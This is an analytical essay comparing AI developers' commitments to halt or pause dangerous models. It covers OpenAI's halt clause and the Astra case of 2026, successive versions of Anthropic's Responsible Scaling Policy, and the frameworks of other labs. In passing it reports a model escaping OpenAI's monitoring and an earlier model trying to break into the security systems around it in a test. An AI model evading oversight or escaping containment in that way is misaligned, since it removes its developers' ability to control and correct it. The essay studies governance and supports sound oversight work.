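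In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of all its publicly released models and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi welcomed this as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, its first model to go through the full retirement process that followed from these commitments.

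Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights has little to do with halting dangerous models. The company retires old models because keeping them available costs money, and haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* notes, citing the company's announcement, that this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights costs far less. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that retirement deprives users of models they value and researchers of models they want to compare, and that it poses risks to safety and possibly to the models' welfare. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

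A duty to delete weights could conflict with this promise, but only for some models. If Anthropic stopped training a model before staff had made significant use of it, the promise wouldn't apply and the company could delete the model. It could presumably also delete a released model's intermediate checkpoints, as long as it kept the final weights. A freeze wouldn't break the promise, because the weights would still exist.

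The conflict arises when a model that customers or staff already use turns out to be too dangerous to store. The sentence in which Anthropic promises to keep weights has no exception for this case, but an earlier version of its safety framework provided for deleting weights that the company couldn't adequately protect. Anthropic could not have followed both rules. A court order would settle the matter, since a voluntary promise doesn't excuse a company from obeying one. Without an order, Anthropic would have to choose which commitment to break, unless it first added an exception to the promise.

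## OpenAI's halt clause and its first use

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing any model that reaches the Critical level of danger until the company has worked out suitable protections. OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, when it had no such model. In August 2026 its tests suggested that Astra might be one, and the company had to decide what its promise meant in practice.

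### The duties at High and at Critical

At High, the framework sets conditions on security and use, but training can continue:

| Field | Security controls for the weights | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external release | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
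| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The clause applies in all three fields, though the cybersecurity version says "security controls standards", which is probably a drafting error.

The halt clause applies until OpenAI has decided what protections a Critical model needs. A separate safeguards rule in the framework requires protections throughout such a model's development.

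### What triggers the halt, and who decides

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

One of the tests for self-improvement could trigger a halt too late. Under this test, a model reaches Critical if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three generations before it had to stop. The alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could apply sooner, but the framework doesn't explain how to recognise one.

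OpenAI also has to test the model at the right time. It routinely tests models before deployment, but during training it tests a checkpoint only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. Such forecasts can be wrong. Pachocki said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

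After the tests, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains. The leadership can also act without consulting the group, which would let it order a halt quickly or avoid one. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and only the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

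Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executives who are supposed to obey the halt clause can rewrite it unless the board objects.

### What "development" covers

The framework doesn't define "development". Further training of the model must count as development, or the clause would stop nothing. That would include reinforcement learning and the inference that generates data for it.

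It is less clear whether employees could keep using the model for other work. The heading of the section on Critical models mentions "internal use and further development" as if the two were different, which would leave internal use outside the clause. But the section's text requires extra safeguards during development regardless of whether or when OpenAI releases the model, which suggests that development includes everything before release. If Heron's developer had the same framework, it could cite the heading to justify keeping its staff's access, and a critic could cite the text to object.

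The clause appears beside a description of what "the model" can do, so it is most naturally read as halting work on that model alone. The framework also covers distilled models whose capabilities increase unexpectedly, but it has no rule that a model made from a Critical one inherits the halt. This might be manageable in biology, where the company could test each related model, but it would defeat the clause's purpose in self-improvement, because the company could stop training Heron and use it to build Heron 2.

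OpenAI can keep a Critical model's weights on its servers under the security controls that apply at High, such as encryption, restricted access and round-the-clock monitoring. It doesn't have to freeze or delete them. OpenAI hasn't yet written a security standard for Critical models, and that standard might require more.

The clause has no exemption for safety work. Read literally, it would forbid further training to make the model safer, even though OpenAI might need to try such training to learn which safeguards work.

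### "Specified" and "in place"

The halt ends when OpenAI has specified the protections, which may be well before it has built them. Suppose Heron's developer wrote its Critical standard over a weekend but needed two months to set up the isolated computers it required. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the halt would end on Monday. For the next two months, only the safeguards rule would restrict work on Heron. That rule requires protections that reduce the risk, but it doesn't require the company to stop all work while it installs them, so managers could continue any work they thought was already safe enough.

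OpenAI doesn't have to publish the standard or get an outsider to approve it. An appendix to the framework lists security practices and examples of safeguards for High, but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was a forecast rather than a promise, but it suggests that OpenAI meant to add the missing material by then.

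News reports have described the requirement differently. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards "in place", which is stronger than "specified". Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* mentioned a duty to add guardrails but not a duty to halt. Both describe something close to the safeguards rule.

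The 2023 version of the framework was stricter on this point. Under it, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards and could continue developing a model only if it scored High or lower. A model that scored Critical therefore needed effective safeguards to lower its score before development could continue. The framework said this limit should not prevent work to make a model safer. OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company replaced that rule.

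OpenAI had a good reason to change the scoring. It had been repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it came to regard as flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if a jailbreak could still get the answers out of it. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI assesses abilities and safeguards separately. But it could have made that change and still required safeguards to be in place before continuing development.

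In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi (2023) welcomed the first version, which exceeded his expectations, but found it very vague in several places. The 2025 version is more detailed about High than about Critical.

### If a rival takes fewer precautions

The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

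Fortune described this in 2025 as a willingness to consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions are tighter than that suggests. But OpenAI can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards, so the protection depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

This provision changes the level of safeguards without mentioning the halt. It could shorten a halt, because a lower standard is easier to specify. OpenAI didn't invoke it in any of its three main posts about Astra that August and September.

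### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It described its new security requirements, and the pause on work that didn't meet them, as a way to carry out "further development of this model" safely, not as a complete halt.

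| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | Stopped | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Activities that fell short of the new security requirements | Activities that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned RL run and a "significant number" of other workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest RL run restarted |
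| 1 September | Critical, with safeguards good enough for release | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | Release begins | General access to the most advanced cyber abilities | Use by customers within limits |

The separate two-week pause in RL followed the Hugging Face attack, so it provides little evidence about the halt clause. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that other research and work on customer products were continuing too. OpenAI has not published what share of Astra's workloads it paused, so the "significant number" could be a fifth of them or nearly all.

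By September OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

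In the same post, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities. Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue would get them next.

### Whether a Critical standard came first

The framework still had no published Critical standard when OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. OpenAI had reported on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for frontier research, with the strictest level for Astra and all cyber-related work. Defining these requirements is close to specifying a standard, though the company didn't call them a Critical standard or add them to the framework.

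The closest thing to a published standard is the section of the 1 September post on the safeguards that Critical abilities require. These safeguards must meet two goals: robustly preventing malicious users from getting Astra's help with the attacks that define the threshold, and quickly detecting and containing harmful actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release.

OpenAI supported its judgement with test results but didn't say what score would count as a pass. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 similar requests, about 85 would get past Astra's own refusals, and other safeguards would have to catch them. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. These results are good evidence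 that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, but they don't show whether it behaved well enough for a more dangerous model, which depends on a standard that outsiders can't see.

### Whether OpenAI honoured the clause

The answer depends on when Astra triggered the clause and on what counts as specifying a Critical standard:

| | The security requirements announced on 7 August were enough | Only the safeguards described on 1 September were enough |
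|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" triggered the clause on 7 August | The halt could end within a day, so OpenAI complied | The halt should have lasted 25 days, so continuing to train Astra was a breach |
| The designation triggered it on 1 September | No halt was necessary | No halt was necessary, because the safeguards appeared the same day |

OpenAI's conduct is a breach on only one of these four readings, and OpenAI could rebut that charge by showing that it had written a complete standard internally before 1 September. The other three readings would require a halt of at most a day. OpenAI held back a good deal of work for weeks, so the clause didn't require most of the delay on those three readings.

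OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, provides some support for the earlier trigger date. It describes OpenAI's cautious past practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. If OpenAI had applied the same practice to the halt clause, the clause would have taken effect on 7 August. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra before the formal designation, but it also continued some of Astra's training.

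OpenAI's account relies on the safeguards rule. OpenAI's three posts never quote the halt clause, and the September post describes Critical as a level that "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". On this view, OpenAI complied by allowing work to continue only where it met the new requirements. The framework gives some support to that approach by telling the Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A complete halt would also have stopped the smaller runs that OpenAI was using to test the safeguards.

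Altman gave a more general explanation, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios. That commitment would justify slowing down, but it is much looser than a promise to halt at a defined threshold.

The case against OpenAI starts from the ordinary meaning of "halt further development", under which a company that keeps training a model, even on a small scale, is still developing it. The clause doesn't mention targeted measures, which appear in a passage about deployment decisions. A critic could add that the September post came four days after the largest run had restarted, although that run was for future versions of Astra and might count as work on another model.

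This argument is strong if the clause took effect on 7 August but fails if it took effect only with the designation. The framework could support either date. It requires extra safeguards both for models already at Critical and for those OpenAI "forecasted to reach" that level, but it doesn't extend the halt clause to forecasts in the same way.

The best-known accusation against OpenAI over Astra concerned a different commitment, its promise in the Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project found no such tiers for Astra or for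 two GPT-5.6 releases.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The reply doesn't address loss of control, a category the framework lacks. The complaint looks well founded about the missing tiers, but that doesn't settle whether their absence breaches the law.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law lets companies choose their own rules as long as they follow them. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague rules. OpenAI never defined "development", so it is much harder to prove that the company failed to "halt further development" than to check whether a document assigns Astra a tier from one to three.

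The halt clause might also be difficult to enforce under SB 53 because it isn't in the Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI published to comply with that law. The framework repeats the definition of Critical cyber abilities almost word for word, as Tier 3. Its rules on safety measures allow "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable. When the risk is too high, they forbid deployment but contain no instruction to halt development.

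### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by the start of December, so there is no new halt clause to compare with the old one. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released a Critical model under the 2025 text.

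OpenAI has described some practices that may go into the rewrite. In September it disclosed that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. The halt clause is unclear about such internal deployment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now, and was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

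Under the halt clause, training can continue until someone decides that the model is Critical. A rule requiring documentation first would stop training until developers produced it, and doubt about the model's abilities would count against continuing. However, the proposal as described covers RL, so the company could still pre-train a new model without the documents. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on who could reject a poor safety case.

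By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews between stages. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The November account says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing each deployment it covers.

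Until OpenAI replaces the 2025 text, the halt clause could matter more in biology or self-improvement than it did for Astra. The safeguards OpenAI described in September were for cyber abilities, and it has published no equivalent for a Critical model in the other two fields. If its next model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would have to stop developing it until it had specified new protections. The length of the halt would depend largely on how much of the standard OpenAI had already written.

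## Anthropic's pause commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first promise to pause, made in 2023, was stricter than OpenAI's halt clause. The company withdrew most of that promise in February 2026 but still delayed training, release and internal use later that year. Successive versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain the original promise and the rules that replaced it.

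### Version 1: pausing before a model becomes dangerous

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required one set of protections before Anthropic trained a model or stored its weights, and another before anyone inside or outside the company used it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures for the next level (Anthropic 2023). Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, including from better algorithms. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

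To pause in time, Anthropic had to notice that a model was approaching the next level. It planned to test models each time their effective compute rose fourfold, counting better training methods as extra computation. It wanted the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If Heron would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning should come at 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next one comes at 396, which is still below 600 and leaves time to stop.

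In practice, nobody could predict the margin that precisely. Anthropic's page of revisions (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that its tests in one field weren't explicitly designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk.

If a test gave a warning and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out how serious the result was. The next step depended on what it found:

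- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its protections in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would "immediately lock down access to the weights", and executives would decide whether to delete them.
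- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers. Existing customers would usually keep it.

Anthropic had to implement the protections before resuming development, whereas OpenAI's clause allows development to resume once the company has specified them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

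The company's one large exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, when it might loosen the rules after consulting governments. Otherwise, competitors' behaviour did not justify loosening them. According to a footnote, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

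### Version 2: what Anthropic would try before stopping

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the promise in general terms. It described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections, but also gave the company ways to avoid stopping.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's framework left open how to treat such a model, so the date Astra triggered the halt clause is disputable.

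A model over the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, the next set above those Anthropic was then using. If the company couldn't provide them immediately, these rules applied:

| Step | Condition | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | A faster or simpler measure gives the same level of assurance | Use it, with approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
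| Withdrawal | No interim measure adequately reduces the risk from use | Replace the model with one below the threshold until the deployment safeguards are ready |
| Deletion | No interim measure adequately protects the weights | Delete them |
| Pause in pre-training | A model in pre-training is at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient |

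Withdrawal and deletion addressed different dangers, so Anthropic might have used only one of them. It expected to need either only rarely because it had convenient interim measures. For example, it could have a weaker model answer questions in a risky field, as it later did with Fable 5, or store the weights on an isolated network.

Read literally, the separate pre-training rule lifted a pause only once the developer met the full security standard, so an interim measure could keep an existing model on sale but couldn't restart a paused run. Security was the only condition, and a footnote allowed training to continue even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready. Heron's developer could therefore have withdrawn Heron from sale and kept training Heron 2.

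The policy was less clear about post-training. Anthropic promised to restrict "further scaling" if safeguards fell short, but the policy gave detailed instructions only for monitoring pre-training. The rule might therefore not have covered a model that gained its dangerous abilities later, through reinforcement learning. The policy also lacked a threshold for hacking, both in version 2, which listed it as an ability to investigate, and in version 3.0, although hacking was Anthropic's main reason for holding back Mythos Preview.

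Two revisions in 2025 left these steps unchanged. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and divided the threshold for AI research into two. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month. It called the revision minor, and it isn't clear that the old wording would have forced a pause, but a company that can change its own security standard can avoid a pause by weakening it.

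A footnote in version 2 also nearly reversed version 1's footnote on competitors. If another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 3: a delay that depends on competitors

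Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model have security roughly at RAND's SL4, enough to resist most operations by leading intelligence agencies. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach that level.

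An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Once Anthropic has such a model, its duty depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay development and deployment? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
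| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, without adequate precautions | No |
| It can't tell which situation applies | It uses its best judgement |

Anthropic's duty in the first row can start before it has finished the model, if completion is imminent. A large lead gives the company time to be careful. In the third row, a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic has no duty to delay even if it considers its own model dangerous. The appendix doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so if Heron's developer were four months ahead, its executives could argue that the lead was significant or that it wasn't.

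After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) still states that the company can't follow the industry recommendations on its own. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI-driven progress at double the normal rate also counts. Progress compounds, so if effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold rise.

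Version 3.1, in April, had also stated explicitly that Anthropic would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", even when the policy didn't require them. The company said this had been true of version 3.0 as well.

### What Roadmaps and Risk Reports require

Version 3 also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic must maintain it and report whether it has met the goals, but it calls them "not hard commitments", so missing one doesn't stop any work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline.

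Anthropic must explain its decisions in Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of its models, the protections in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all public models, as well as internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks, the company must publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment.

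The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether work can continue. If their case relies heavily on the dangers that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must also approve the report. An outside reviewer must comment on any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewer has 30 days and can publish a harshly critical verdict, but can't veto the decision. The comments may arrive after the board has seen the report.

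### The three versions compared

The seven questions for a stop clause give different answers for each version:

| Question | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A test warns that a model is near the next level, and protections aren't ready | Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold, and can't provide the safeguards immediately | A highly capable model, combined with a clear lead or with competitors that have better precautions |
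| What does it stop? | Training; sometimes access to the weights or sales to new customers | Pre-training; if interim measures fail, also use of the model or storage of its weights | "AI development and deployment", not defined further |
| Which models? | The model that triggers the warning, in training or on sale | The model over the threshold, and any in pre-training that are at least as capable | Highly capable models; possibly others when Anthropic leads |
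| Who decides? | Mostly unspecified; executives decide on deletion | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, sometimes with the board and the trust |
| What is exempt? | Earlier models that customers already use; emergencies | Work covered by interim measures; Anthropic may lower its standards if a competitor crosses a threshold | Everything, if a careless competitor is close |
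| How long does it last? | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| What lifts it? | Protections in place, or proof of a false alarm | The required standard | A strong safety argument, matching competitors' precautions, or losing the lead |

Suppose Heron's developer finds halfway through training that Heron could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and that the company's security is inadequate. Under version 1, the developer would stop the run and lock down the weights. Under version 2, it could move the weights to an isolated network but would still have to pause pre-training until it met the full security standard. Under version 3, it would have promised to maintain its existing protections against such weapons, but would have to stop training only if Heron was also highly capable and one of the two competitive situations applied.

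### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

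Anthropic also couldn't say in advance which tests future models should face or which protections they would need. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so it now prefers to ask developers for a convincing argument that their models are safe. Ideally, outside bodies would judge every leading developer's arguments. Until they do, Anthropic would rather promise what it can achieve alone and use public goals to put pressure on its staff.

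RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the argument about competitors. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If only Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall.

The same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose extra safety work would raise Anthropic's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%, but the delay might let another company take its place. If the chance of that is *p*, the chance of a good outcome is 0.85(1 − *p*) + 0.60*p*, which exceeds 80% if *p* is below 20%. A six-week delay might meet that condition where an indefinite one would not. The percentages are invented, and a company that trusts itself more than its competitors will naturally choose numbers that favour continuing.

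### What critics object to

Critics object that the original pledge was unconditional. They argue that it stated when Anthropic would pause, and that the company could have made this depend on equivalent promises from others if it had meant to. In their view, calling the change an update understates it, because it removed the policy's central promise. The text of version 1 largely supports them, because its exception covered only extreme emergencies and its footnote ruled out using the danger of other models as an excuse. Anthropic can cite the footnote in version 2, but that allowed weaker safeguards only in a specific situation. Version 3 makes competitors' behaviour part of the condition for any promised delay.

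Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front so that others copy its safety practices. In his criticism of the November essay, thezvi objects that this encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the racing. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by giving up the lead during a pause than its argument implies, though Amodei thinks the example works better from the front.

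The timing of the change also raises doubts. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Under version 2, once Anthropic couldn't rule it out, it would have had to treat the model as over the threshold and explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. The old rule might soon have become harder to satisfy. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid a pause, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

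### The delays of late 2026

The policy doesn't appear to have required any of the steps Anthropic disclosed in November. Amodei describes them as "voluntary and unilateral actions".

The six-week delay to pre-training would have been compulsory if Anthropic had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, and also had a clear lead. The first condition may have been close to being met. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration resembles the policy's test of doubled progress, though it covers a narrower set of tasks and uses a different baseline. The second condition is much harder to meet because, according to Amodei, Anthropic's American competitors are close behind. The duty to match safer competitors is also unlikely to explain the delay, since OpenAI had twice lost control of its models that year.

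The pause on general releases is the closest to an existing duty. Version 3 requires Anthropic to keep its safeguards against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they were under ASL-3. Anthropic might therefore have had to hold back a new model if its classifiers were too weak for it, but Amodei presents the pause as voluntary. The only obvious basis in the policy for delaying full internal deployment was the same competitive conditions, and version 3.0 has no equivalent of the 14-day wait.

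These choices weaken the strongest form of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since Anthropic did delay alone and accepted the disadvantage. They are still consistent with a more modest argument that the right length of delay depends on how close competitors are. RogerDearnaley suggests that this delay lost Anthropic relatively little ground because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems and Chinese developers were finding it harder to distil American models. If he is right, Anthropic was weighing its competitors' positions much as version 3 recommends.

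Anthropic paused for those six weeks without a pledge to do so, although critics had expected that a company without one would never pause. The critics have a stronger case that pauses are less reliable without a pledge. Version 2 would have required Anthropic to delay pre-training if the next model needed security that wasn't ready, whereas version 3 allowed it to start the run in January with that work unfinished.

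Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects an employee would expose the delay if it were fake. Version 3 of the policy gives staff a formal way to report breaches, and an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Ending a voluntary delay early wouldn't breach the policy, so neither safeguard clearly applies.

That could change if Anthropic turns its choices into rules, as Amodei hopes to do over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The framework may be a proposal for governments, and like any roadmap goal, it isn't binding.

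## What Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would stop

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to set limits on the severe risks it would accept and to publish a framework explaining how it would keep its models within them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep it within those limits.

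This promise covers training as well as release, but it was voluntary and each company sets its own limits. It also leaves open whether training may continue while engineers are still trying to make a model safe.

Microsoft traces its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to the Seoul commitments. Amazon cites its endorsement of them in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and Google DeepMind (2025) called them an important step. The table compares the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, both from April 2026. "Required" means the company must stop the activity or, for weights, tighten security when its protections fall short. "Possible" means the wording is unclear or leaves the choice to the company.

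| Company | Training | Internal deployment | External release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Possible, if it judges security inadequate | Required for high-risk uses of models that speed up AI research | Required | Possible: security levels are recommendations |
| Meta | Required at its Critical level | Possible: "deployment" includes staff use, but some rules don't apply to it | Required | Required, with a commercial exception at Critical |
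| Microsoft | Required if it can't reduce the risk enough | Possible: "deployment" has no definition | Required | Required |
| Amazon | Silent | Silent | Required | Required, with no fixed level |

### Which frameworks can stop training

Microsoft's clause is the closest to the Seoul promise. If the company identifies a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until safety methods have improved enough. Microsoft repeats this commitment in a report published under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

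Microsoft also checks its most advanced models for warning signs during pre-training, early enough to interrupt training, and again after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. Models that show frontier abilities then get a closer examination. However, Microsoft hasn't yet defined danger levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so its executives would have to recognise an unmanageable risk of either kind without a threshold. Microsoft also doesn't specify which models the pause covers. The clause comes at the end of a passage about retesting a model with its safeguards in place, so the pause probably applies to that model and not its successor.

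In its earlier framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the Critical level and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. In April 2026, it changed the instruction for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

The detailed rule could still halt training, although the new label sounds much weaker. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only after it has finished its risk assessments and "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that lower the risk to Moderate or below, whereas OpenAI's halt clause requires the company only to specify its safeguards. Meta has also made the High and Critical levels easier to reach, because a model now usually needs only to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be essential to it.

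The summary table in Meta's framework sets a looser condition than the detailed rule. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", so managers who wanted to continue could cite the table when critics cited the rule.

Meta's definition of development includes evaluation as well as training. Read literally, the rule would stop Meta from evaluating a Critical model until it had finished the risk assessment, which requires evaluating the model. Meta presumably wouldn't apply the rule this way, but the framework has no exemption for safety tests.

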